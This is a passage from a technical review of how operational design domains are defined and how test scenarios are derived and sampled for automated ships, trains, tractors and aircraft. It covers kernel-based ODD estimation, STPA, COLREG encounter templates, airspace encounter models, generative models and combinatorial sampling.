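- The variety of conditions across Europe would have required too much data, so they narrowed the area to Germany.

The example is constructed and no tractor was tested, but it shows that a few sentences about concrete situations can reveal gaps that are hard to see in a list of attributes. Felske and colleagues' stopping rule is weaker. They regard an ODD as verified once nobody can think of another scenario that would change it, so the result depends on who takes part.

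One of their changes was to exclude people of 2 metres or more, after a scenario with a very tall person at the edge of the field showed that the imagined detector might mistake them for trees. A farmer can postpone work when there is snow on the ground but can't keep tall people off a footpath. The tractor can't stop for them either, because it would first have to recognise them as people. An exclusion reduces risk only if a person or a device can detect the excluded condition in time.

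### A shunting yard cut into small pieces

In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) removed conditions from the ODD. They argue that a broad ODD leads to too many test cases to count, and that developers should start with a "micro-ODD", a section small enough to test systematically, then build up a mosaic of such sections.

The description covers a single movement in the Munich North shunting yard, in which a locomotive leaves one track, passes several switches and stops on another. The movement takes place between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., under a clear sky and with hardly any wind. The description adds operational conditions, which specify the task, to the three road categories. It leaves coupling to other wagons for later.

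They also replaced the usual list of objects with plain cubes, because a list with people, deer and fallen branches is never complete and a locomotive has to stop for anything on its track. The cubes have edges of 0.5 to 3 metres, from the smallest object the locomotive must detect to roughly the size of a freight wagon.

Schäfer and Cichon ran 56 tests of KaITrain, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the yard. Among the switches, the locomotive stopped for cubes on its own track that were smaller than 2 metres, but it failed with larger ones because the software's default settings didn't group their laser reflections into a single object. It also stopped for cubes on the neighbouring track that weren't in its way. The software's map described 1.5 kilometres of track with 27 points, about one every 58 metres, so the map misplaced the curves.

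The micro-ODD described only the yard and the task, not the clustering settings or the map. The tests found both faults because little else varied. However, the cubes can't show whether the laser scanner would detect a thin cable, a dark coat or a person lying between the rails, so the mosaic will eventually need pieces with realistic shapes and surfaces.

### A second ODD for the learned component

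In aviation, EASA calls the operating conditions for the whole system its "operational domain" and uses "operational design domain" (ODD) only for those of the machine-learning component. The road term ODD corresponds to EASA's operational domain, so readers who move between the two fields may need to check which meaning a document uses.

The component needs its own description of operating conditions because its input is sensor data, not the weather or ships themselves. Werner starts from the system's table and adds a fourth category and two columns. The category, operating parameters, covers influences from other parts of the system. One column gives the distribution of each attribute as well as its range, because a measured error rate holds only if the data in operation follow the same distribution as the test data. The other column lists the sensor that supplies each value.

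Werner then converts the attributes into what the sensor delivers. For example, if the ferry's camera produces images 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a four-metre kayak 200 metres away is about 33 pixels wide when seen from the side near the centre of the image. From the front, the kayak is only 60 centimetres wide and covers about 5 pixels. The direction a kayak points belongs in the component's ODD because it changes the image so much, even though it hardly matters to a harbour master.

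The component's ODD may be wider than the system's. Developers might train the ferry's detector on visibility down to 300 metres, even though the ferry may sail only when visibility is above 500 metres, so that the detector doesn't become unreliable right at the limit. Werner tried the method on an airborne collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of advice for pilots. The method produced a more detailed ODD than earlier descriptions of the same use. More detail doesn't in itself make the ODD more complete, and experts still have to review it for completeness.

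Werner used the second issue of EASA's guidance. EASA has since opened a consultation on a proposed third issue that extends the guidance to more autonomous systems and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

### One taxonomy for several environments

Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang needed an ODD for a drone and found that existing taxonomies mostly covered roads (*Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design*, 2024). These taxonomies left out airspace classes, weather that changes with altitude, and birds, and their descriptions of terrain covered little more than the shape and surface of the road.

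The revised classification replaces the top level with a division into natural and man-made surroundings, each divided into things that change and things that stay put. It also adds a category for noise and interference under both. Natural noise includes dolphin clicks, which can disturb an underwater drone's communications, and man-made noise includes radio interference. Lanes and traffic signs become examples of man-made objects instead of separate headings.

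The taxonomy covers land and air so far, with sea and space to follow. Its general headings work well as prompts, but users must do most of the work of deciding what each one covers. For example, "static natural objects" could mean a reef or a mountain.

Al-Shareefy and colleagues also grade conditions from A (ideal) to E (extremely challenging). The grades make it quick to compare sites, but difficulty depends on the equipment. Darkness, for example, hinders a camera but not radar. Testers should therefore keep the measured values alongside any grade.

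### Estimating the ODD from recorded data

All these methods rely on experts to write the limits. Experts can usually give a range for each attribute, but they find it harder to specify dependencies between attributes, especially those involving weather. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the ODD from records of operation.

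Each record is a point x whose coordinates are the measured conditions, such as wind and current. Around every recorded point xᵢ the method places a kernel, a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The matrix Σᵢ sets the kernel's width in each direction. A second formula combines the kernels into a single score between 0 and 1:

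α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A condition belongs to the estimated ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Suppose a ferry has records at wind speeds of 6 and 8 m/s, and both kernels have a width of 1 m/s. At 7 m/s, each kernel contributes 0.61 and the combined score is 0.85. At 10 m/s, the combined score is 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, a wind speed of 7 m/s is inside the ODD and 10 m/s is outside.

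The method sets kernel widths from the typical gap between neighbouring records, and gives isolated records narrower kernels so that one odd recording can't admit a large region. If the developers also have examples of forbidden conditions, it shrinks nearby kernels until those examples score below a set limit. Developers choose what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, say 10 percent, and the method uses records held back for the purpose to set the threshold. That error rate is guaranteed only if future records resemble those held back.

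Christensen and colleagues first ran Monte Carlo tests, which use random points, on ODDs with known boundaries. One was a square with a corner cut off. They scored the ranking of points by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.73 with five records, 0.95 with fifty and 0.999 with 10,000.

With fixed widths, more data made the estimate extend further past the true boundary, by up to 3.4 units on a square with sides of 10. Setting the widths from the data reduced this to 0.1. In a harder test with five attributes, 1,000 records and a threshold of 0.5, the method accepted 86 percent of the points outside the true ODD. A threshold therefore can't simply be carried over from one problem to another.

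The aviation test used two parts of a collision avoidance system, one for vertical manoeuvres (622,110 recorded states) and one for horizontal manoeuvres (385,925 recorded states). The table compares the estimates with the known ODDs.

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conditions that were truly inside the ODD | over 99% | over 99% |
| Conditions inside the ODD that the method accepted, lowest threshold above zero | 63% | 66% |
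| The same, with the threshold set for 10% mistaken exclusions | 59% | 46% |

The method rarely accepted a condition it should have rejected, but it rejected between a third and a little over half of the valid ones. This is consistent with the 10 percent target, which applies to conditions like those in the records, because the test also included parts of the ODD that the records didn't cover. For a safety limit, rejecting valid conditions is better than accepting invalid ones, but an operator who used the estimate would still have to halt the system in many conditions it could handle.

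The shape matters because a convex hull, the tightest surface without dents that encloses all the records, can also enclose conditions absent from them. In a further test, Christensen and colleagues removed all records in which two aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and 8 seconds of their closest approach. The convex hull of the remaining records still accepted 55 percent of test points from the removed region. The kernel method accepted 4.2 percent, or 0.55 percent when it also received the removed records as forbidden examples.

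Records show the conditions in which a system has operated, but it may not be safe in all of them. If crews have sailed in fog for years and been lucky, the estimated ODD will include fog. The method also depends on which conditions someone chose to record. It can find an unexpected dependency between wind and current, but not the effect of a sun angle that nobody measured. Christensen and colleagues therefore present it as a supplement to expert judgement.

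### Do human categories fit a learned model?

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, doubt that better tables solve the problem. People divide the world into categories such as fog, rain and pedestrians, but a neural network processes arrays of numbers, so the boundaries of the conditions in which it works may not match any of the table's rows. Their example is a detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus. A careful engineer might list both buildings and buses without thinking of that combination.

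Ryan and McDermid conclude that refining the human description and collecting more data will "plug a few more holes", but possibly at a disproportionate cost, and may create false confidence. They would rather examine the trained model to find out where it actually works. Engineers would translate the gaps this reveals into real-world terms, deal with the dangerous ones elsewhere in the system where possible, and retrain only when nothing else is effective enough. Ryan and McDermid say they don't know how feasible this is. Retraining can also move the gaps, so the examination would have to be repeated.

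The shunting tests support part of the objection. The locomotive failed with the large cubes, although most people would expect a large obstacle to be easier to detect than a small one. The cause was an ordinary clustering program rather than a neural network, so human expectations can mislead engineers even about hand-written software.

One reply is that an ODD has to serve people as well. A ferry's crew must decide at the pier whether to sail, and they can check the wind and visibility but not a pattern of activity inside a network. Ryan and McDermid partly accept this, since they start from a description in human terms and want to translate their findings back into those terms.

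EASA's separate ODD for the component also narrows the gap, because it describes pixels, sensor noise and distributions. But engineers still have to think of each attribute, and they are unlikely to think of a mural of a bus. Estimating the ODD from data has the same limit, since people choose what to record.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to using the ODD to predict where a learned model will fail, and much less to using it to state where people may operate the system. Developers can keep the table to state those operating limits and search for failures without assuming that its rows predict where they occur.

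### How a missing attribute shows up

An incomplete ODD often reveals itself in the test results, when runs with the same ODD values end differently. Lukić, Sprockhoff and colleagues (2023), of the German Aerospace Center, provide an example. They tested software that detects other aircraft in camera images, using a flight simulator. Their simplified ODD had two attributes: the other aircraft's altitude relative to their own, from −100 to 100 feet, and the two aircraft's combined speed, from 0 to 500 knots. They logged this encounter:

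| Latitude of the other aircraft | Relative altitude (feet) | Combined speed (knots) | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.970° | 100 | 400 | no |
| 63.974° | 100 | 399 | no |
| 63.978° | 100 | 400 | no |
| 63.982° | 100 | 399 | yes |
| 63.986° | 100 | 400 | yes |
| 63.990° | 100 | 403 | yes |
| 63.994° | 100 | 399 | no |
| 63.998° | 100 | 400 | no |

The second and fourth rows have identical ODD values, but the software detected the aircraft in only one of them. The detections form a single block about 900 metres long, which suggests they depended on something that changed with position. The most likely candidates are distance and whether the aircraft was in the camera's view, neither of which is in the ODD.

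Lukić and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the ODD held for this combination of values. A second run at 200 feet also produced three detections in eight entries, and they extended the altitude range to that height. They describe the work as a minimal example and say that a complete ODD needs more attributes, but two runs at about 400 knots can't support a claim about all speeds from 0 to 500 knots.

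The missing attribute also makes the detection rate meaningless. The rate was 37.5 percent (three detections in eight), but a log that started earlier, with the aircraft further away, would probably have given a lower figure for the same software and the same ODD values. A vague attribute has the same effect. If the ferry's ODD required only "good visibility", the testers might run every scenario with 5 kilometres of visibility and the crew might sail with 600 metres, and both would be within the ODD.

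When passes and failures share the same ODD values, testers can look for the cause in a fixed order. They first repeat one concrete scenario exactly. If the result changes, the system or the simulator behaves randomly, and they need many runs to estimate a failure rate. If the result stays the same, they divide the ranges more finely, since a limit may lie inside a range they treated as uniform. If passes and failures are still mixed, they search the logs for another quantity that separates them and add it to the ODD. Testers should therefore log more quantities than the ODD lists. Lukić and colleagues could identify position as a possible cause only because they recorded latitude, which wasn't in their ODD.

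## Deriving scenarios from rules, hazards and records

A ferry's operational design domain (ODD) can list kayaks, but it doesn't describe what a kayak might do in front of the ferry. Developers can take that behaviour from traffic rules, hazard analyses, accident reports or recordings of ordinary traffic. All of these yield functional scenarios, which testers then turn into logical ones. A scenario set drawn from any one of these sources leaves out certain kinds of danger.

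### Traffic rules

COLREG distinguishes three ways in which two power-driven vessels in sight of each other can meet. In a head-on encounter, both turn to starboard. In a crossing, the ship with the other on its starboard side gives way, while the other "stands on" (keeps its course and speed). In overtaking, the faster ship keeps clear. The ship under test can have either role in a crossing or an overtaking, so there are five types of encounter.

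In *Generating Structured Set of Encounters*, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues turned these five types into templates for DNV, a Norwegian ship classification society. Under COLREG, a ship is overtaking rather than crossing if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam. COLREG gives no angle for head-on encounters, only "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses", so they chose a tolerance of 5 degrees, which users can change.

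The templates work backwards from the meeting point. The tester sets the tested ship's speed and course, the time until the ships meet, the ratio of their speeds, and the bearing β at which the other ship first appears, measured from the tested ship's bow. Suppose the tested ship covers a distance d before the meeting and the other ship covers r. By the law of cosines, the other ship must start at a distance s from the tested ship:

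s = d cos β ± √(r² − d² sin² β)

In DNV's basic give-way crossing, the bearing is 20 degrees, the speed ratio is 0.8 and the ships meet after 12 minutes. If the tested ship sails at 10 knots, d is 2 nautical miles and r is 1.6, and the formula gives two starting distances, 3.3 and 0.43 nautical miles. From 3.3 miles, the other ship approaches on the starboard bow and the tested ship has to give way. From 0.43 miles, the other ship is heading almost the same way and the tested ship is overtaking it. Because the same inputs can produce encounters under different rules, DNV's software checks the type of each encounter it generates and rejects those that don't match the request.

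COLREG has no explicit rules for complex encounters among several ships. Pedersen and colleagues build such situations by combining encounters and classifying each pair of ships separately. The tested ship's duties can then conflict, for example when it must hold its course for one vessel and turn away from another.

The templates do not cover sailing boats, vessels engaged in fishing, or fog, for which COLREG has separate rules. They also give little help with people who break the rules. A tester can easily program the other ship to ignore its duty to give way, but COLREG does not list the ways real crews do so. Fields without traffic rules, such as farming, need a different starting point.

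### Hazard analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding dangerous commands, whether or not any part has failed. Analysts name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Then they draw a diagram of which person or device controls which, and check each command for four ways it could cause a hazard. The table applies these to an invented harbour ferry whose software can order it to slow down.

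| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't give it | The ferry keeps its speed while a kayak crosses ahead |
| The software gives it when it shouldn't | The ferry slows abruptly with another vessel close behind |
| The timing or order is wrong | The ferry starts to slow only when the kayak is 20 metres away |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The ferry speeds up again while the kayak is still crossing |

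Each example is an unsafe control action. To turn one into a scenario, the analysts have to find a cause. In the last row, the ferry might speed up because its software deletes any object that the camera hasn't seen for five seconds. In the functional scenario based on this cause, a kayak approaches the ferry's route, the ferry slows down, and the kayak passes behind a moored workboat and comes out into the ferry's path.

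The logical scenario needs ranges for the kayak's speed, say 1 to 2 metres per second, and the workboat's length, say 4 to 20 metres. The kayak is out of view for roughly the length divided by the speed. At 1.5 metres per second, a 12-metre workboat hides the kayak for eight seconds, so the software deletes it and the ferry speeds up. A 6-metre workboat hides it for only four seconds, and the ferry behaves correctly. Testers should therefore choose speeds and lengths that give times both below and above five seconds. The analysis also provides the pass criterion that the ferry must not speed up until the kayak has cleared the ferry's route.

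A COLREG template would probably not produce this scenario, because the danger comes from how long the software keeps an object in memory, not from the angle at which the two craft meet. However, the analysts found it only because they knew about the five-second limit, which a port authority testing a finished product might not know.

STPA also doesn't indicate how often a scenario will occur, and it generates many scenarios. Ten commands, each with four unsafe forms and three causes per form, would produce 120 functional scenarios. STPA is weakest on learned components. Analysts can easily write "the detector misses the kayak", but they can't work out from a control diagram which images will make that happen.

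### Accident reports

Accident reports describe combinations of circumstances that someone has already failed to handle. *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms* (Lee, Namgung and Kim, 2026; first published online October 2025) builds scenarios from 19 ship collisions in South Korean waters between 2019 and 2023, 12 in the open sea and 7 in port.

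For each collision, they retrieved the ships' tracks from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the position broadcasts that larger ships send out. They then searched within four miles for other ships that could have influenced the crews' decisions, and found 11, near six of the collisions. They made each ship in turn the tested ship. The 38 ships that collided and the 11 others gave 49 scenarios, 29 in the open sea and 20 in port. Because these scenarios show the same 19 collisions from different ships, they are less varied than 49 separate events would be.

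The reports include details that rule-based templates lack. Thirteen of the 19 collisions happened at night, and one happened in a current of 4.5 knots. Ships also changed speed and course on the way to the collision, so an encounter could begin as one type and end as another, especially in port. The DNV templates instead start each ship on a fixed course at a fixed speed.

Lee and colleagues compared their open-sea scenarios with the Imazu problem, a set of 22 encounters that the Japanese researcher Imazu proposed in 1987 and developers still use. They concluded that four of their scenarios had no counterpart in it. This number is doubtful because the study's tables contradict each other. Imazu's second encounter is a crossing in one table and head-on in another, and much of the latter table repeats the rows for the Korean port collisions. None of Imazu's 22 encounters involves another ship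 overtaking the tested ship, which did happen in the Korean collisions, and this finding doesn't depend on the table with the repeated rows.

Lee and colleagues also excluded fishing vessels, pleasure craft, anchored ships and anything slower than 4 knots from their selection, though a harbour ferry has to avoid all of these. They haven't yet run a collision-avoidance system on the scenarios, so it isn't known whether the set finds faults that simpler sets miss.

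Scenario sets based on accidents have two further limits. They cover situations where human crews failed, but software may handle those well and fail where any crew would manage. Collision reports also don't record how many similar encounters ended safely, so testers can't use them to estimate how dangerous a situation is. Lee and colleagues plan to add near misses and ordinary encounters.

### Statistical models of air traffic

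Recordings of ordinary traffic can show how often each kind of encounter happens. Aviation engineers have used them since the 1980s to test airborne collision avoidance systems. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) explain in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* that radar data contain too few near misses for engineers to rely on replaying real encounters. Engineers instead build a statistical model of the recorded encounters, called an airspace encounter model, and use it to generate millions of new ones.

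Engineers build a statistical model of aircraft encounters by searching radar tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close together. From each pair they extract variables such as altitude, airspeed, turn rate, angle of approach and the distance at which the aircraft passed each other. They then fit a joint probability distribution to these variables. Treating them separately would produce impossible traffic, because the variables are related. Aircraft at high altitude, for example, tend to fly faster.

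Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built their models with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which variables depend directly on others. One network generates the starting situation. A second, called a dynamic Bayesian network, generates each following moment from the one before. For instance, an aircraft's next vertical rate depends on its current vertical rate, its altitude layer and the class of airspace. Because each variable depends on only a few others, the engineers had to estimate thousands of probabilities instead of hundreds of millions.

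Suppose the data show that a descending aircraft continues to descend each second with probability 0.95 and otherwise levels off. After 30 seconds, it is still in its original descent in 0.95³⁰, or 21 percent, of the generated encounters. In the rest, it has levelled off at least once and may have started another manoeuvre. Earlier models allowed only one manoeuvre in each dimension, although radar tracks showed that aircraft often made several.

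The first American model, from 1984, used 1,683 encounters recorded at 12 radar sites, while Lincoln Laboratory later used 427,367 encounters from 134 sites. Engineers run each generated encounter with and without the collision avoidance system. The risk ratio is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an internationally accepted safety measure.

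An encounter model is valid only for traffic like that in its data. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, set out several limits:

- The model covers two aircraft at a time, and only about the last minute before their closest approach.
- It doesn't represent particular places, such as the approach path to a given airport.
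- Its radar data, from December 2007 to August 2008, included few if any unmanned aircraft, so engineers need to take special care when they use it to test drones.

Later models partly address the last limit. According to *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021), they learn from position broadcasts that volunteers collect, and there are separate models for different types of aircraft. The quality of these models depends on where the receivers are and what they can pick up. Katz and colleagues note that engineers have to rely on expert knowledge for aircraft too new to have left any records, such as air taxis.

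Encounters generated for one purpose may also be wrong for another. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) warns that encounters meant to trigger a last-minute avoidance maneuver may not suit a system designed to keep aircraft well apart. Most of these encounters begin with the aircraft already too close together.

### New encounters from ship tracks

Ship researchers are now trying something similar with neural networks. The August 2026 revision of *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios*, a framework first published in March 2026, uses a year of AIS tracks from an area of about 6 by 4 kilometres in the Singapore Strait. Filtering left 1,094 northbound and 2,310 southbound tracks, each lasting 10 to 15 minutes.

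The framework first generates tracks for single ships. It uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each track into a short list of numbers (here 100) and rebuild the track from them. Small random changes to the numbers produce new tracks that resemble real ones. A calibration step then shifts and stretches the new tracks so that their average position and spread come close to those of the real tracks.

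The second stage combines single tracks into encounters. For crossings, it pairs 192 northbound tracks with 192 southbound ones and tries each pair with 21 time shifts of up to five minutes either way, giving 774,144 candidates. It keeps those in which the ships are on converging courses of the right type and come within 0.05 nautical miles (93 metres) of each other.

The researchers measured realism by comparing the generated tracks with those of ships held back from training. The bounding box around the generated tracks had 98.0 percent of the area of the box around the real tracks for northbound ships, and 99.8 percent for southbound ones. Without calibration, which directly adjusts the tracks to match real averages, the figures were 84.2 and 88.8 percent. Much of the measured realism therefore comes from this step. Box area is also a crude measure, since a few stray tracks can enlarge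 the box.

The model ranked first of the 11 compared on several other measures, including the similarity of the tracks' shapes. It ranked seventh and eighth on the average distance between generated and real tracks, but this matters less because a model can score well on average distance by producing the same typical track repeatedly.

All these measures concern single ships, and the evidence about encounters is much weaker. The angle between the two courses is around 90 degrees in the generated crossings and around 180 degrees in the head-on encounters, but the framework had already discarded pairs that didn't fit the intended type. The angles therefore show that the filter works but are little evidence of how ships actually meet in the strait.

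The framework also generates the two tracks separately, so neither ship reacts to the other. In the real encounter the paper shows for comparison, one ship had already begun to turn away. Generated ships may therefore hold their course longer than real crews would. Testers also cannot estimate how often an encounter occurs, as they can with an airspace encounter model, because the number of generated encounters depends on the chosen time shifts and distance limits.

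Any method that learns from AIS misses small boats without transmitters and encounters that haven't happened yet. Bolbot, Gkerekos and Theotokatos (2021), in *Ships traffic encounter scenarios generation using sampling and clustering techniques*, therefore sample from the full range of every parameter. Their example combines a 75-metre cargo ship with a 6-metre sailing boat and a 12-metre speedboat off the Norwegian coast. This covers situations absent from recordings, but the results aren't weighted by likelihood, so a sailing boat at 10 knots appears as often as one at 4 knots.

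### Generated camera images

Tracks are enough to test software that plans a ship's route, but testing a camera-based detector requires images. In *Towards Scenario-based Safety Validation for Autonomous Trains with Deep Generative Models*, Siemens engineers Decker, Bhattarai and Lebacher (2023) tried to generate such images for trains. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Their network kept the layout of a railway scene and changed the light or weather, so that they could test the same scene in sunshine, under cloud, at night and in snow.

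They converted 1,360 test images in this way and gave them to a program that labels each part of a scene. The table shows how much the program's labels overlapped with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Object | Original images | Generated night images |
|---|---|---|
| Rail tracks | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| People | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Vehicles on the rails | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Sky | 0.95 | 0.14 |

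The drop for people and vehicles may be less alarming than it looks, because the generator often distorted scenes containing people, cars or buildings. The program may have failed to recognise a person because the picture no longer showed one properly. Decker and colleagues recommended that a person inspect the images case by case, which removes much of the benefit of generating them automatically.

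They proposed comparing their generator with diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step. Diffusion models have since replaced adversarial networks for most image generation, and researchers also use related methods to generate traffic. *DiTSG* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) presents one such method for aircraft approaching Incheon airport in South Korea. Unlike the ship framework, this method generates all the aircraft in a scene together, so each track depends on the others.

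Yoon and colleagues trained and tested the model on 991,665 two-minute scenes from 2024. Each scene starts six seconds after the previous one, so the data amount to about 50,000 non-overlapping scenes. The generated scenes differed from the training data almost as much as unseen real scenes did, which suggests that the model wasn't just copying.

The remaining flaw is that in about 1 in 1,000 generated scenes, two aircraft came within 3 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically at the same time, breaking the separation limits. This never happened in the real test scenes. Such scenes do little harm in studying and training air traffic controllers, the uses Yoon and colleagues designed the model for. They matter for safety testing because a tester would be most interested in them, and the real test data contain none to compare them with.

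### Fixed sets and fresh scenarios

Whatever the source, testers must choose between keeping a fixed set of concrete scenarios and generating new ones for each test. A fixed set lets them compare two systems, or two versions of the same system, on identical tasks, but developers can adjust their software until it passes those particular scenarios.

Pedersen and colleagues built the best-known recent scenario set for ships from their templates. It has 55 situations in which the tested ship meets one, two or three others. Five situations have one encounter, 15 have two and 35 have three. These counts match the number of ways to choose one, two or three encounters from five types when repeats are allowed, so the set appears to include every combination of up to three.

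DNV has published its set of 55 situations with all their values and intends it for "pre-screening". A system that fails any of them needs correcting before further testing, while one that passes moves on to larger numbers of generated encounters and to methods that search for failures. Pedersen and colleagues criticise the older Imazu problem because its ships always start in the same positions, although a small change in speed or course can completely change how a navigation system behaves. The same criticism applies to testing that uses only DNV's 55 situations.

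MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software*, a trade-press article from October 2026, reports that the Maritime Research Institute Netherlands (MARIN) tested Robosys Automation's commercial navigation software on the 55 scenarios in simulation. MARIN assessed whether the software avoided collisions, complied with COLREG and returned to its route afterwards. MARIN also used dense traffic taken from AIS records, fishing vessels, navigation close to shore, randomly generated encounters and cases written by experts.

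The article states that MARIN obtained performance scores but doesn't give them or say how many scenarios the software passed. The headline's claim that Robosys "validates" its software also goes further than the text. According to MarineLink, the campaign was part of developing MARIN's test facility, which is meant to be able to validate such systems "once mature". The article is therefore evidence that an independent institute ran the tests, not that the software did well in them.

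A perfect score on the 55 scenarios would show that the software can handle the basic situations under COLREG. It would not support any estimate of the failure rate, because the scenarios aren't a random sample of real encounters and every developer can practise on them beforehand. Even if they were a random sample, the rule of three would give 95 percent confidence only that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 18 encounters.

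Aviation also uses fixed sets of encounters. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes sets that engineers generally accept as standards for measuring collision avoidance systems. One comes from a statistical model based on nine months of radar data, so its encounters reflect real traffic, which DNV's 55 were not meant to do. Engineers designed another for aircraft that hover.

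Fixed sets also go out of date. By 2008, the American encounter models were more than a decade old, and Kochenderfer and colleagues found that they did not reflect the growth in regional jets or the smaller vertical distances that regulators had begun to allow at high altitude.

Testers can get most of the benefits of both approaches by running a public set alongside a new one drawn from the same logical scenarios. Suppose a ship passes 54 of the 55 public scenarios (98 percent) but only 850 of 1,000 new ones (85 percent) with slightly different speeds and bearings. The gap suggests either that the developers tuned the software to the public set or that the public values happen to be easy. If two companies are competing, both systems should face the same 1,000 new scenarios, which neither company should see in advance.

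To make tests with newly generated scenarios repeatable, testers should record the generator's version, its settings and the random seed, the number that determines its random choices. They can also add every scenario that exposed a failure to a permanent set and rerun that set after each software update. The set will become more useful for catching old mistakes, but its pass rate will become less informative about new ones, because the developers will have fixed the software against each scenario in it.

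## Selecting concrete scenarios by sampling and search

A logical scenario in which a kayak crosses ahead of a harbour ferry might have ten parameters: the speeds of both craft, the angle between their paths, the kayak's starting distance, the speed and direction of the wind, the current, the visibility, the height of the sun, and the length of a moored workboat that may hide the kayak. Testers have to pick a value for each parameter before they can run the scenario.

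Testers can select concrete scenarios by sampling or by search. Sampling ignores how the system performed in earlier runs, so the results fairly represent the whole parameter space. Search uses earlier results to choose scenarios that are more likely to cause failures. It usually finds more failures than sampling but gives a biased estimate of how common they are.

### Spreading samples over the ranges

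Random draws are the simplest form of sampling. If a fraction q of the parameter space leads to failure, n independent draws find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1 in 1,000, the probability is 63 percent for 1,000 draws and 95 percent for 3,000. This probability does not depend on the number of parameters. If testers draw values with the same frequencies as in real operation, the share of failed runs estimates how often the ferry will fail in this kind of encounter.

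Random draws leave gaps, though. If testers draw ten wind speeds between 0 and 10 m/s, on average three or four of the ten 1 m/s intervals will contain none.

Latin hypercube sampling prevents such gaps. For ten scenarios, testers cut each parameter's range into ten equally likely slices and draw one value from each slice. They then shuffle each parameter's ten values separately and combine them into scenarios. Every slice of wind speed and of visibility appears exactly once. The method doesn't guarantee any particular combination, so the strongest wind may never occur with the poorest visibility. Testers also can't add an eleventh scenario later without putting a second value in one slice of each parameter's range.

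A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points in which each new point falls into a gap left by the earlier ones. For one parameter scaled from 0 to 1, the list begins with 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, followed by the odd multiples of 1/8. Because the list is fixed, testers can stop and resume anywhere in it, and another laboratory can reproduce the same scenarios.

No method can fill a space with many parameters. Bolbot, Gkerekos and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing*, measured the typical gap between neighbouring Sobol points as a share of each parameter's range. With ten million points, the gap was 0.002 percent for two parameters and 12 percent for 18 parameters. With 18 parameters and only 10,000 points, it was 18 percent, so a thousand times as many scenarios narrowed the gap by only about a third.

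### Covering every pair of values

Combinatorial testing covers every combination of values within small groups of parameters, rather than every combination across all parameters. The most common version, pairwise testing, requires every value of each parameter to occur at least once with every value of every other parameter. The table shows a pairwise design for three parameters with two values each, which needs four tests instead of the eight required to cover all full combinations.

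| Test | Wind | Light | Other craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | calm | day | kayak |
| 2 | calm | night | motorboat |
| 3 | strong | day | motorboat |
| 4 | strong | night | kayak |

The number of tests saved grows quickly. If testers choose five values for each of the ten parameters in the ferry scenario, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 full combinations. But the ten parameters form only 45 pairs, each with 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, so testers have 1,125 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers 45 of these because it fixes a value for every parameter.

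At least 1,125 / 45 = 25 tests are therefore needed. Twenty-five would be enough only if no pair occurred twice, which is possible for up to six parameters of five values but not for ten. In practice, ten parameters take a few dozen tests.

The method works if failures depend on few parameters. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the method's underlying principle and cites a study in which six or fewer parameters caused most known failures. Tests that cover every pair of parameter values can still miss failures that depend on more than two parameters. A design of 40 tests includes at most 40 of the 125 combinations of any three parameters, so on average it misses more than two-thirds of failures that need one particular combination. Covering all combinations of three parameters takes at least 125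 tests, and all combinations of six takes at least 15,625.

To use a pairwise design, testers also have to reduce each continuous range to a few values. If they test workboats of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 metres, they can't tell whether the ferry begins to fail at 9 metres or at 11. Pairwise designs are best suited to categorical parameters, such as vessel type, sensor setting or weather. Testers can use a pairwise design for these and draw speeds and distances at random within each test.

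### From 10,000 ship encounters to 62

Even a modest sample may be too large for an expensive simulator or a trial at sea, so Bolbot and colleagues kept only part of theirs. Their example has a cargo ship, a sailing boat and a high-speed craft in an area of 3 by 3 nautical miles. Twelve parameters set the vessels' positions, speeds and directions, and six set the current, waves and wind.

The researchers drew 10,000 encounters from a Sobol sequence. They calculated how close the three vessels would come to each other and to the shore, and how soon, if all three held their course and speed. They kept the 1,810 encounters that rules based on these figures marked as hazardous and discarded the rest.

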